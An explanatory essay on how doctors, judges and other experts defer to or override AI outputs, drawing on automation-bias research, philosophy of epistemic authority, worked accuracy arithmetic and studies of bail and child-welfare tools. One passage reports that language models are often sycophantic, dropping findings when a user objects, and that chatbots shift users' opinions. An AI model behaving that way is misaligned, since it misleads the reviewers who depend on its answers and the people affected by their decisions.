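# Deference to AI in expert work, and procedures for challenging AI outputs

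## How experts come to rely on an AI's answer

Doctors, lawyers, teachers, consultants and officials now often start their work from an AI system's output, such as a marked-up scan, a draft contract clause, a proposed grade or a risk score for a benefit claim. The expert who must accept, change or reject that output is its reviewer. Reviewers rarely have time to redo the work, so they often defer, meaning they accept an answer because of who or what gave it, without settling the question on their own evidence. People also defer to colleagues, textbooks and laboratory instruments, and professional work would stop if they didn't. But AI, which now outperforms experts on many tasks, still fails on others, and reviewers often can't tell from the output alone whether it is right. Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones both do harm.

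Research on how experts come to rely on a machine's answers is older than today's AI. Psychologists and engineers began studying it in control rooms and cockpits in the 1980s, while psychologists working on forecasting repeatedly found people who refused to use a formula that forecast more accurately than they did.

### One scan, from image to treatment

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department at night after a fall. A technician takes a CT scan of his head, and software that checks for bleeding inside the skull flags nothing. The on-call radiologist looks through the images, agrees, and signs a report of "no bleed". The emergency physician reads the report and either sends the man home or, if his symptoms suggest a stroke, considers a clot-dissolving drug, which could make an overlooked bleed much worse.

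A challenge is any step that tests an AI output against evidence or reasons, before or after anyone acts on it. The radiologist can raise one before signing, while the images are on the screen and there are perhaps a few minutes to spare. A colleague or superior can reopen the case later, for example a senior radiologist who rereads the night's scans, or the emergency physician who finds the man drowsier than the report suggests. The man or his family can also ask for another look because his headache is getting worse. He has evidence that nobody else has, though he may not know that the hospital uses such software.

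An override is a decision by the responsible expert that departs from the AI output. For example, the radiologist might see and report a thin line of blood that the software did not mark. A challenge can also end in acceptance. A radiologist who checks the images properly and reaches the same answer as the software has challenged its output and is no longer deferring to it.

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, give a sense of how often AI detectors and radiologists miss bleeds on head scans. They ran three detectors on 3,902 scans taken at a Stockholm emergency hospital in late 2022. The hospital used none of the three at the time, so its radiologists had read the scans without AI. A total of 176 scans showed a bleed. The best detector, made by Aidoc, returned 3,704 negative results, of which 17 were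 wrong. Bleeds are rare, so even a detector that never flagged anything would have been right on about 95% of scans. The on-call radiologist, typically still in training, missed 24 bleeds. A board-certified radiologist who reread every scan within a few days caught 16 of those, and each of the other eight was flagged by at least one detector.

The on-call radiologist and Aidoc's software missed partly different bleeds. The software flagged 17 of the 24 bleeds that the radiologist missed, and the radiologist found 10 of the 17 that the software missed. So a department that always went with the software would have missed 17 bleeds, one that ignored it would have missed 24, and one that settled every disagreement correctly would have missed 7. That last figure is an ideal, because it assumes a radiologist who dismisses every false alarm and accepts every true one. Järlevi and colleagues also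 counted a scan as clean whenever both radiologists and all three detectors found nothing, so these numbers leave out any bleed that all five missed. Still, the gap between 7 and the other two figures is roughly how many misses such a department could avoid by handling disagreements well.

### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Over-reliance is accepting AI outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting outputs that are right. Both terms describe outcomes, while deference describes the grounds on which someone accepted an output. Deference is unjustified when the evidence available to the expert did not support trusting the source on that question. A reviewer with good evidence that a source is accurate on exactly this kind of question may defer sensibly and still accept one of its rare mistakes. That mistake counts as over-reliance even though the deference was justified.

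Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount contrary evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as with the man sent home. It also leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, as when the detector marks a harmless calcium deposit as blood and the radiologist reports a bleed. The distinction is less clear when software prints "negative" instead of showing nothing, because a radiologist who then misses the bleed has also followed wrong advice. Such explicit verdicts seem to influence radiologists. In the chest X-ray pilot *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a false "no abnormality" raised radiologists' miss rate from 2.7% to more than 20%.

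Stated authority means the signs of competence that come with an output, such as an "AI" label, confident wording, claimed expertise or citations, as distinct from its measured accuracy. A regulator's approval can be another such sign. All three detectors in the Stockholm comparison had the European CE mark and clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, but Aidoc's found 90% of the bleeds while the other two found 61% and 64%.

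### Cockpits and control rooms

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, and that automation makes people worse at both tasks. Manual skill fades without practice, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves, because people build and keep that knowledge by using it. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a running sense of what the plant is doing, which operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire. Conditions are also likely to be unusual when the operator has to take over, so the task calls for more skill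 than average.

Watching was no easier for operators. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also described a problem that closer attention would not solve. If a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no independent standard for checking those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. An operator who disagrees cannot find where the computer's reasoning differs from their own unless the designers have made it work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A radiologist going through images is busier than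 an operator watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but the radiologist has the same problem when checking a system that makes better decisions.

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, studied how people respond to a fallible automated aid when they have the means to check it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

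Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions; one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so blind faith in the aid is a poor explanation for their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

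People who retell this experiment tend to leave out that the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group. The aid created new errors but prevented a larger number of old ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the new errors do. Every event on the simulator counted the same, which is seldom true in a cockpit or a hospital.

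Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots received a false engine-fire message during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

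That mismatch is a reason to be cautious about what reviewers say about their own habits. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists in a US network that used a bleed detector. Only four agreed that they looked less thoroughly at a scan once the software had labelled it negative. The radiologists' answers may be accurate, but the pilots would also have given a reassuring answer.

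### The opposite error

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it.

Forecasting researchers had met this resistance for decades. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and showed that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies found that their average advantage was about 10%. Experts and laypeople still often preferred human judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used five experiments to identify part of the reason. In the main set-up, participants predicted how well business-school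 applicants had later performed. They first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, made predictions of their own, did both, or did neither, and those who did either saw the true result after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay over ten further rounds.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and nearly twice as large on a second task about airline traffic. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen the human forecasts and knew the model had done better. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but mostly did not lose confidence in a person who made larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues called this preference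 for a less accurate human forecaster "algorithm aversion".

These participants were students and online workers with a few dollars at stake, and they had to choose whether to use the model for all ten rounds, whereas a reviewer can usually decide case by case. Later work also suggests that the aversion is modest and depends on the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled experiments on 76,142 people and found an average consumer aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied by domain and was changing quickly. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need personal treatment.

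Feedback may explain why people followed a faulty cockpit aid but abandoned a superior formula. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every forecast, so they could see each of the model's mistakes. Someone who follows a wrong instruction during a busy task may never learn that it was wrong. The experiments differ in many other ways, but if this explanation is right, people will tend to rely too much on systems whose errors they don't notice and give up too early on systems whose errors they see.

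The radiologists in the US survey look more like Dietvorst's participants. Half trusted the detector when it agreed with them, but only 3% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Their distrust may be justified, since fewer than one in five considered its false-alarm rate acceptable. But a detector can't serve as a safety net if radiologists trust it only when it agrees with them. In Stockholm, Aidoc's software disagreed with the on-call radiologist on all 17 of the extra bleeds it found. About a third of the US radiologists also felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the detector.

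### What language models change

The aids in these experiments each did one job, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can write about almost any subject. The older findings seem to apply to these models too. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, though the size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

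An operator could learn over months where a particular alarm tended to fail. A language model, by contrast, drafts a contract, summarises a patient's history and comments on an essay in the same fluent voice, so its tone doesn't show which of these tasks it does badly. This probably matters most at the edge of a reviewer's competence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced software developer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a developer knows enough to feel comfortable but may not know enough to spot the agent's mistakes.

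*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also describes a shift in experts' work from producing to evaluating and verifying, which puts the lawyer or consultant in roughly the same position as Bainbridge's operator. It cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Experts' skills may also fade. In one clinical study cited by Bengio and colleagues, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced.

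Language models give reasons for their conclusions, which appears to answer Bainbridge's complaint on one point, but they do so for wrong answers as well as right ones. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, so a reviewer cannot assume that the stated reasons produced the answer. The reasons are still useful because one that names a precedent or a measurement gives the reviewer something to look up, which an unexplained flag on a scan does not.

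Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model can also respond to a reviewer's objections. It can give its sources, consider a missing fact or set out the case against its own conclusion. But its responses are less informative than they look because these models are often sycophantic, meaning they produce answers that fit the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. If a model drops its finding when a radiologist objects, it may have responded to the evidence in the objection or merely to the fact that someone objected. The model can also influence the reviewer. In another experiment in the 2026 safety report, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested.

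## Deciding when deference is justified

A reviewer may know that an AI system is usually more accurate than they are and still not know what to do when its answer looks wrong. Philosophers have long argued about the human version of this problem, in which a patient has reasons to doubt what a good doctor says. They call the doctor an epistemic authority, meaning a source much better placed than the person consulting it to find the truth about a subject. They disagree about what the patient should do with their own reasons once the doctor has given an opinion.

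### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

One answer is that the authority's verdict preempts, or replaces, the patient's reasons. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had practical authorities such as governments in mind. As Benjamin McMyler explains Raz's account, authorities settle questions about what to do by giving people preemptive reasons for action. When a police officer waves a driver to the left, the driver is supposed to turn left without weighing the signal alongside the traffic and the distance. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. As Jäger (2015) states her thesis in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, someone who realises that an authority believes a claim should adopt the belief and replace all their earlier reasons on the matter with the fact that the authority believes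 it.

The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. Suppose a doctor is right more often than a patient on a certain kind of question. The patient's own reasons can change the outcome only by leading to a different answer from the doctor's, and on the whole those answers will be worse. So a patient who wants to be right as often as possible should set those reasons aside. Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the argument also counts against partial deference, since any weight the patient gives to their own evidence risks lowering their accuracy.

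Some philosophers accept preemption but reject Zagzebski's argument for it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren argues that she follows Raz too closely and overlooks important differences between authority over action and authority over belief. One difference is that a police officer's signal can make turning left the right thing to do, because drivers mainly need to follow the same instructions, whereas a radiologist's report can't change whether there is blood in the skull.

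The rival answer is the total evidence view, on which the patient adds the authority's verdict to the reasons they already had, perhaps as a very weighty one. Lange lists Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy among its defenders. One of their objections is that preemption makes people give up good grounds for a belief, including grounds that support what the authority told them. Lackey is a less clear case than the others, since she argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

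If a trusted doctor suddenly prescribed 4,000 pills a day, preemptionists and their opponents would both want the patient to stop trusting the doctor. They disagree about which reasons the patient may use. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that laypeople faced with expert testimony should not use their own reasons from within the expert's field. On that view, the patient needs another kind of reason, such as general knowledge about how people take medicine.

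The analogy with reviewers becomes strained here because a radiologist checking a detector's output isn't a layperson. The radiologist's own reading of the scan is good evidence, though somewhat less good on average than the detector's, and it's not obvious that anyone should disregard it.

### When an override raises accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. Then both are right on 72 questions (90% of 80), only the AI is right on 18, only the expert is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the 26 questions that only one of them gets right.

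A team that always follows the AI gets 90% right. An expert who overrides the AI at every disagreement is left with their own answers, 80% of which are right. Someone who could pick the right side of every disagreement would get 98%, missing only the 2% of cases where both are wrong.

Real experts are somewhere in between. On a yes-or-no question, every correct override turns a wrong answer into a right one, and every incorrect override does the reverse. If the expert overrides *n* cases out of 100 and a share *q* of those overrides are right, the number of correct answers is

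90 + *nq* − *n*(1 − *q*) = 90 + *n*(2*q* − 1).

This is above 90 only if *q* is more than one half. Ten overrides of which six are right bring the score to 92, while ten of which four are right bring it down to 88. An expert who chose disagreements to override at random would be right in 8 out of 26, or 31%, and so would lose ground by overriding. (With more than two possible answers, some overrides swap one wrong answer for another and change nothing. Correct overrides then only have to outnumber the ones that threw away a right answer.)

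The track-record argument works for an expert who can't tell good disagreements from bad ones, but it doesn't show that weighing one's own evidence always lowers accuracy. If yes and no are equally likely, the AI's verdict has odds of 9 to 1 of being right and the expert's has odds of 4 to 1. If the expert knows nothing more than the two verdicts, the odds in a disagreement are 9 to 4 in the AI's favour, and an expert who weighs them properly will side with the AI every time, as a preemptionist would. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when the expert's evidence is better than usual. Suppose that a radiologist reads a particular scan with a level of confidence that proves right 95% of the time. Those odds are 19 to 1, which beats the AI's 9 to 1, and an override would be right about 68% of the time. This only helps radiologists who are in fact right more often when they feel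 more confident.

An expert who discards their own reading also loses information when it agrees with the AI's. In the example, the two agree in 74 cases and are right in 72 of them, so agreement should raise the expert's confidence to 97%. A strict preemptionist would stay at 90%. The difference matters if the next step is a dangerous drug that a doctor would give only when nearly certain.

The threshold of one half applies only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a "yes" is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, changing the AI's "no" to "yes" is worthwhile when the chance of a "yes" is above 1/(1 + *c*). For example, if a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should change the AI's "no" to "yes" when the chance of a bleed is above 10%, and should dismiss a bleed that the AI has flagged only when more than 90% sure there is none. With the 90/80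 figures, even an expert with no special evidence should change the AI's "no" to "yes" if a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

But that last figure depends on how common the condition is. If only one case in twenty is a "yes", and the expert and the AI are each as accurate on those cases as on the rest, an expert who says "yes" against the AI's "no" will be right about 2% of the time. A miss would then have to be more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm to justify following the expert.

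Shared errors also affect whether deference is justified. An AI and an expert may both fail on the same blurry scan or rely on the same mistaken record. In the table, their accuracy is still 90% and 80%, but both are assumed to be wrong in eight cases instead of two.

| Cases out of 100 | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
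| Only the expert right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Correct if someone settles every disagreement correctly | 98 | 92 |

An override still has to be right more than half the time, but far fewer overrides would now be correct, because the AI is right in 12 of the 14 disagreements. Agreement is also less reassuring, because 8 of the 86 agreed answers are wrong, compared with 2 of 74 before.

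In the Stockholm head scans that Järlevi and colleagues studied, the on-call radiologist and the best detector missed seven of the same bleeds. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three misses. The overlap is presumably because some bleeds are hard for anyone to see. When only one of the two found a bleed, it was the detector 63% of the time. These figures cover only scans with a bleed and ignore false alarms, so they don't measure the overall accuracy of either. They do suggest that practice falls between the two columns of the table, with the AI more accurate but a radiologist who can recognize its errors still able to make a fair number of good overrides.

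### Lange's four conditions

Lange proposes a rule for finding them. He thinks that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities in narrow fields, but he rejects preemption for them. One reason is that people who know a system's good record may assume it has already taken their own evidence into account. Another is that such systems don't hesitate or show doubt when they are out of their depth, as a human expert might. His rule is to defer by default, and to withhold or revisit deference if any of the following holds:

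- The question is outside the domain in which the AI has a validated record.
- There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
- The expert has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The parts of this reply about domain and bias fully answer the track-record argument, although preemptionists have no reason to object to them. A figure of 90% is an average over the cases used to test the system. It gives little support for deferring to a detector on a scan of a two-year-old if the hospital validated the detector on adults, or on a type of scan where the detector is known to fail.

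Challenging an AI's answer is also easy to justify when a comparable source disagrees with it. If two AI systems are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, then when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right. The expert's own verdict breaks the tie and will be right 80% of the time. If the two systems tend to make the same mistakes, each system's answer is weaker evidence of whether the other is right, but a disagreement is still a good reason to look again.

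Lange's last condition is too easy to meet. It is central to the argument because an AI can't weigh evidence it never saw. For example, a detector that reads only the images can't account for the patient's worsening headache. But experts can nearly always point to something the AI didn't have, and Lange asks only whether the AI plausibly missed it, not how often experts who override on such grounds are right. A preemptionist can therefore also apply the track-record argument to the expert's judgement that an exception is warranted. If a team's overrides for "evidence the AI lacked" are right 30% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the team would do better to ignore such evidence until it learns to use it.

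This suggests that Lange's conditions are better used as a list of things to check than as permission to override the AI. Whether an expert should act on one of them depends on how past overrides of that kind have turned out. The rule is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. Lange describes the AI's output as one reason among others, but his rule requires the expert to defer whenever none of the four conditions is met.

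Lange also hopes that looking for exceptions will keep experts' skills alive. That may be optimistic, since Bainbridge's operators lost their skills while spending their shifts watching for rare problems. In 2025, Lange thought that few systems would easily qualify for default deference, which requires sustained accuracy in the system's field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. AI has become much more accurate since then, but higher accuracy meets only the first of these requirements.

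### How good overrides are in practice

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a bail court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a new offence before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which the algorithm recommended detention.

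A lenient judge releases more defendants and will see more of them misbehave, but may still be good at predicting who will. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They relied on the court assigning judges to cases more or less at random, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

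On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to override.

The skilled judges were hard to pick out in advance. They had about as many years of experience as the others, overrode the algorithm about as often, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of information that the algorithm didn't have seemed to set them apart. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else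 had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Nearly all of these judges could have claimed to meet Lange's condition about extra evidence, yet most of them made things worse by overriding. A court that wanted to keep the good overrides would have to look at each judge's results, because seniority would be almost no help in identifying which judges to trust.

Child-welfare screeners have done better. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline workers a tool that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The workers decide whether to send an investigator. The tool flags a case if it predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered a glitch that had fed wrong inputs into the tool, often zeros in place of real values, so some scores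 were too high or too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and looked at how workers had responded to the faulty ones. Workers sent an investigator in 66% of all flagged cases, but in only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against around 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these decisions, as more than half of the underestimated cases they visited in this range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

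A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), which has the same main title, used regression analysis and also found that workers overrode appropriately in most cases. It found a slight tendency towards automation bias when workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case.

These workers had two advantages that the judges mostly lacked. They could look up the correct values behind a faulty score in the county's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the judges, who were measured against an algorithm that was working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly tested whether workers noticed a malfunction, by checking their decisions against the score that the tool should have shown. Someone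 who is good at noticing malfunctions might still add nothing when the tool works properly.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, come closer to testing that. They ran a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in another US child-protection agency, where teams of workers could consult a similar score for only some families. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 29% among children whose teams had the score. Grimon and Mills then estimated how well the algorithm could have done alone, under assumptions that favoured it, and found that the workers and the algorithm together did as well or better, though the estimates are imprecise. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history, which let workers pay more attention to new information in the call that the score didn't cover. Among children the algorithm rated as high-risk, workers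 also identified some who later came to little harm.

A more recent trial also supports the use of risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a risk score, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial compared supervisors with and without the score, so it shows that the score helped them but not whether their overrides improved on it.

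All of these tools calculate a number from a fixed set of records. A language model can also read the call notes or the police report, so experts using one will probably have extra evidence of their own less often than these workers did. If so, good overrides will be rarer with newer systems, and today's experts may not improve on them as much as Grimon and Mills's social workers apparently improved on their tool.

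### Objections that do not turn on accuracy

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to start by asking when to defer to an AI, because an AI can't be an authority. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, attacks the analogy between a layperson's trust in an expert and a user's trust in an AI. People who draw this analogy tend to argue that experts and AIs are both "black boxes" to the outsider and so deserve the same blind trust. Boisseau denies that this follows from their shared lack of transparency. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They think AI may be a new kind of case, something that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

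Others object that AI lacks something authority requires. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise involves understanding, which AI systems lack, and that only a person combined with an AI they have learned to use well can be the real authority. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue that doctors want to know what causes what, while medical AI offers accurate correlations. They conclude that, for now, it should remain one of the doctor's tools, subject to the authority of medical practice.

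It's unclear how much this objection matters to a reviewer. The track-record argument requires only that the source be right more often, not that it understand anything, and people already defer to thermometers. If an AI is right in 18 of 26 disagreements, a doctor who overrides it each time will still harm more patients than one who never does, even if we call it a "tool". The objection has more force as a warning about unfamiliar cases, because someone who knows why a treatment works has some idea of when it will stop working, which a correlation alone doesn't provide. But that is a reason to be careful about the domain in which the AI has proved itself, which Lange's rule already covers.

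Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, raise a different worry, about what deference does to the expert. They regard following a system without checking easily available evidence as negligence. They call it "strong" automation bias when people look at contrary evidence and follow the system anyway, and they argue that this is wrong in two ways.

Deferring to AI can undermine an expert's autonomy. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine an experienced radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, concludes that it probably isn't benign, but discharges the patient anyway. The radiologist has acted against their own belief, so in a sense the action wasn't theirs. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this argument doesn't apply to a radiologist who trusts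 the software more than themselves, since that person is acting on what they believe.

Deference can also breach a duty to the patient. They argue that people are kept in high-stakes decisions so that someone will judge the case and answer for the decision with reasons that concern this patient. They think "the system is usually right" is insufficient on its own because it isn't that kind of reason. They find an error caused by such deference more troubling than the same error made by a fully autonomous system.

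This last claim is hard to accept in general. Doctors act on laboratory results every day because the laboratory is usually right, and few patients feel wronged by it. In the 90/80 example, the expert had some reason to disagree in all 18 of the disagreements where the AI is right. An expert who insisted on their own judgement in those cases would be exercising their agency in a way that left the patient worse off. Jovchevski and colleagues do accept that deference can be rational, especially when a system is far better than people at something they can't check. They also allow an expert to follow the output after critical reflection. So an expert arguably meets their requirement by asking whether the contrary evidence is of a kind that usually outweighs the AI's output, and deferring if it isn't.

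Their way of identifying bias is also a problem. They cite an experiment in which pathologists replaced their own estimates with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases. Switching improved the answer in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38, and they count only the 38 as bias. But the pathologists did the same thing in all 67 cases, and couldn't have known at the time whether switching would help.

The argument is more convincing about habits than about single decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who repeatedly gives up correct judgements for wrong outputs, without coming to trust the system any less, is no longer responding to evidence. That seems right, and the habit also fails by the standard of accuracy. But an expert can't detect it, even over many cases, without a record of their own judgements before seeing the AI's answers and of who turned out to be right.

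## Measuring how far a team defers

Such a record needs four entries for each case: the answer the reviewer would have given without the AI, the AI's output, the reviewer's decision, and the correct answer. The last entry usually takes the most time and work to get. A hospital may have to wait for a follow-up scan, and a law firm may have to ask a partner to redo a sample of clauses without seeing what the reviewer decided. Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI would be easier, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of reliance, argues that trust ratings don't show whether people follow an AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

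### Acceptance, passed errors and final accuracy

Suppose reviewers check 200 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. They accept 12 of the wrong outputs and 171 of the 180 right ones, which is 183 in total, or 91.5%. This rate alone is weak evidence of deference, since reviewers who made no mistakes would have accepted 90%.

It is more useful to know what share of wrong outputs the reviewers accepted and what share of right outputs they rejected. They accepted 12 of 20 wrong outputs (60%) and rejected 9 of 180 right ones (5%). Suppose that reviewers correct every wrong output they reject, and that every right output they reject becomes wrong. The final answers are then right in 171 + 8 = 179 of the 200 cases (89.5%), one fewer than the AI alone got right (90%). Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and here 8 of 17 were.

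The assumption about corrections is generous for open-ended work. A doctor may see that a suggested diagnosis is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. If that happened in three of the eight cases, accuracy would fall to 88%.

More generally, let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, and *r* the share of right outputs that they reject. Under the same assumption, final accuracy is

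(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) + *e*(1 − *a*),

and review improves on the AI only if *e*(1 − *a*) is larger than *r*(1 − *e*). With *a* at 60% and *r* at 5%, the break-even point is an AI that is wrong about 11% of the time. The same reviewers would add 4 percentage points to an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases and take about 4 points away from one that is wrong in 2%. In practice *a* and *r* would probably change too, as errors became rarer and harder to spot. Still, a department could go from helping to harming simply because it bought a better AI and kept reviewing in the same way.

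Now suppose the department introduces a procedure for challenging outputs and repeats the count on 200 similar cases. The table shows two possible results.

| | Before | After: more suspicion | After: better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 5 of 180 (3%) |
| All outputs accepted | 91.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
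| Final accuracy | 89.5% | 84.5% | 94.5% |

A manager who tracked only the errors that got through would see an improvement in the middle column, even though final accuracy drops by five points. That change might still be worthwhile if accepting an AI error does more than about twice as much harm as changing a correct answer to a wrong one. In the last column, accuracy rises by five points, but a manager who tracked only acceptance would see almost no change.

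A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the vendor updates the AI in between or the mix of cases changes. Starting half the reviewers on the procedure a few months before the rest helps with both problems, because the two halves can then be compared while they use the same AI and review cases from the same period.

### What the experts would have done without the AI

A team's final accuracy also needs comparing with that of the experts alone. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measured this baseline simply, by giving each physician four to six difficult written cases and withholding AI advice on one, chosen at random. Without advice, the physicians chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47%), although most had long clinical experience. Someone who saw only a team's score with the AI, and assumed that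 experts get such cases right, would badly misjudge the AI's effect on them.

The unaided figure matters even more for measuring over-reliance, because a doctor can make the same mistake as an AI without copying it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment that separates the two. Doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background, where doctors could not see it, their diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). So most of what looked like deference may have been doctors and the AI independently making the same mistake. The remaining gap of about 16 points could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

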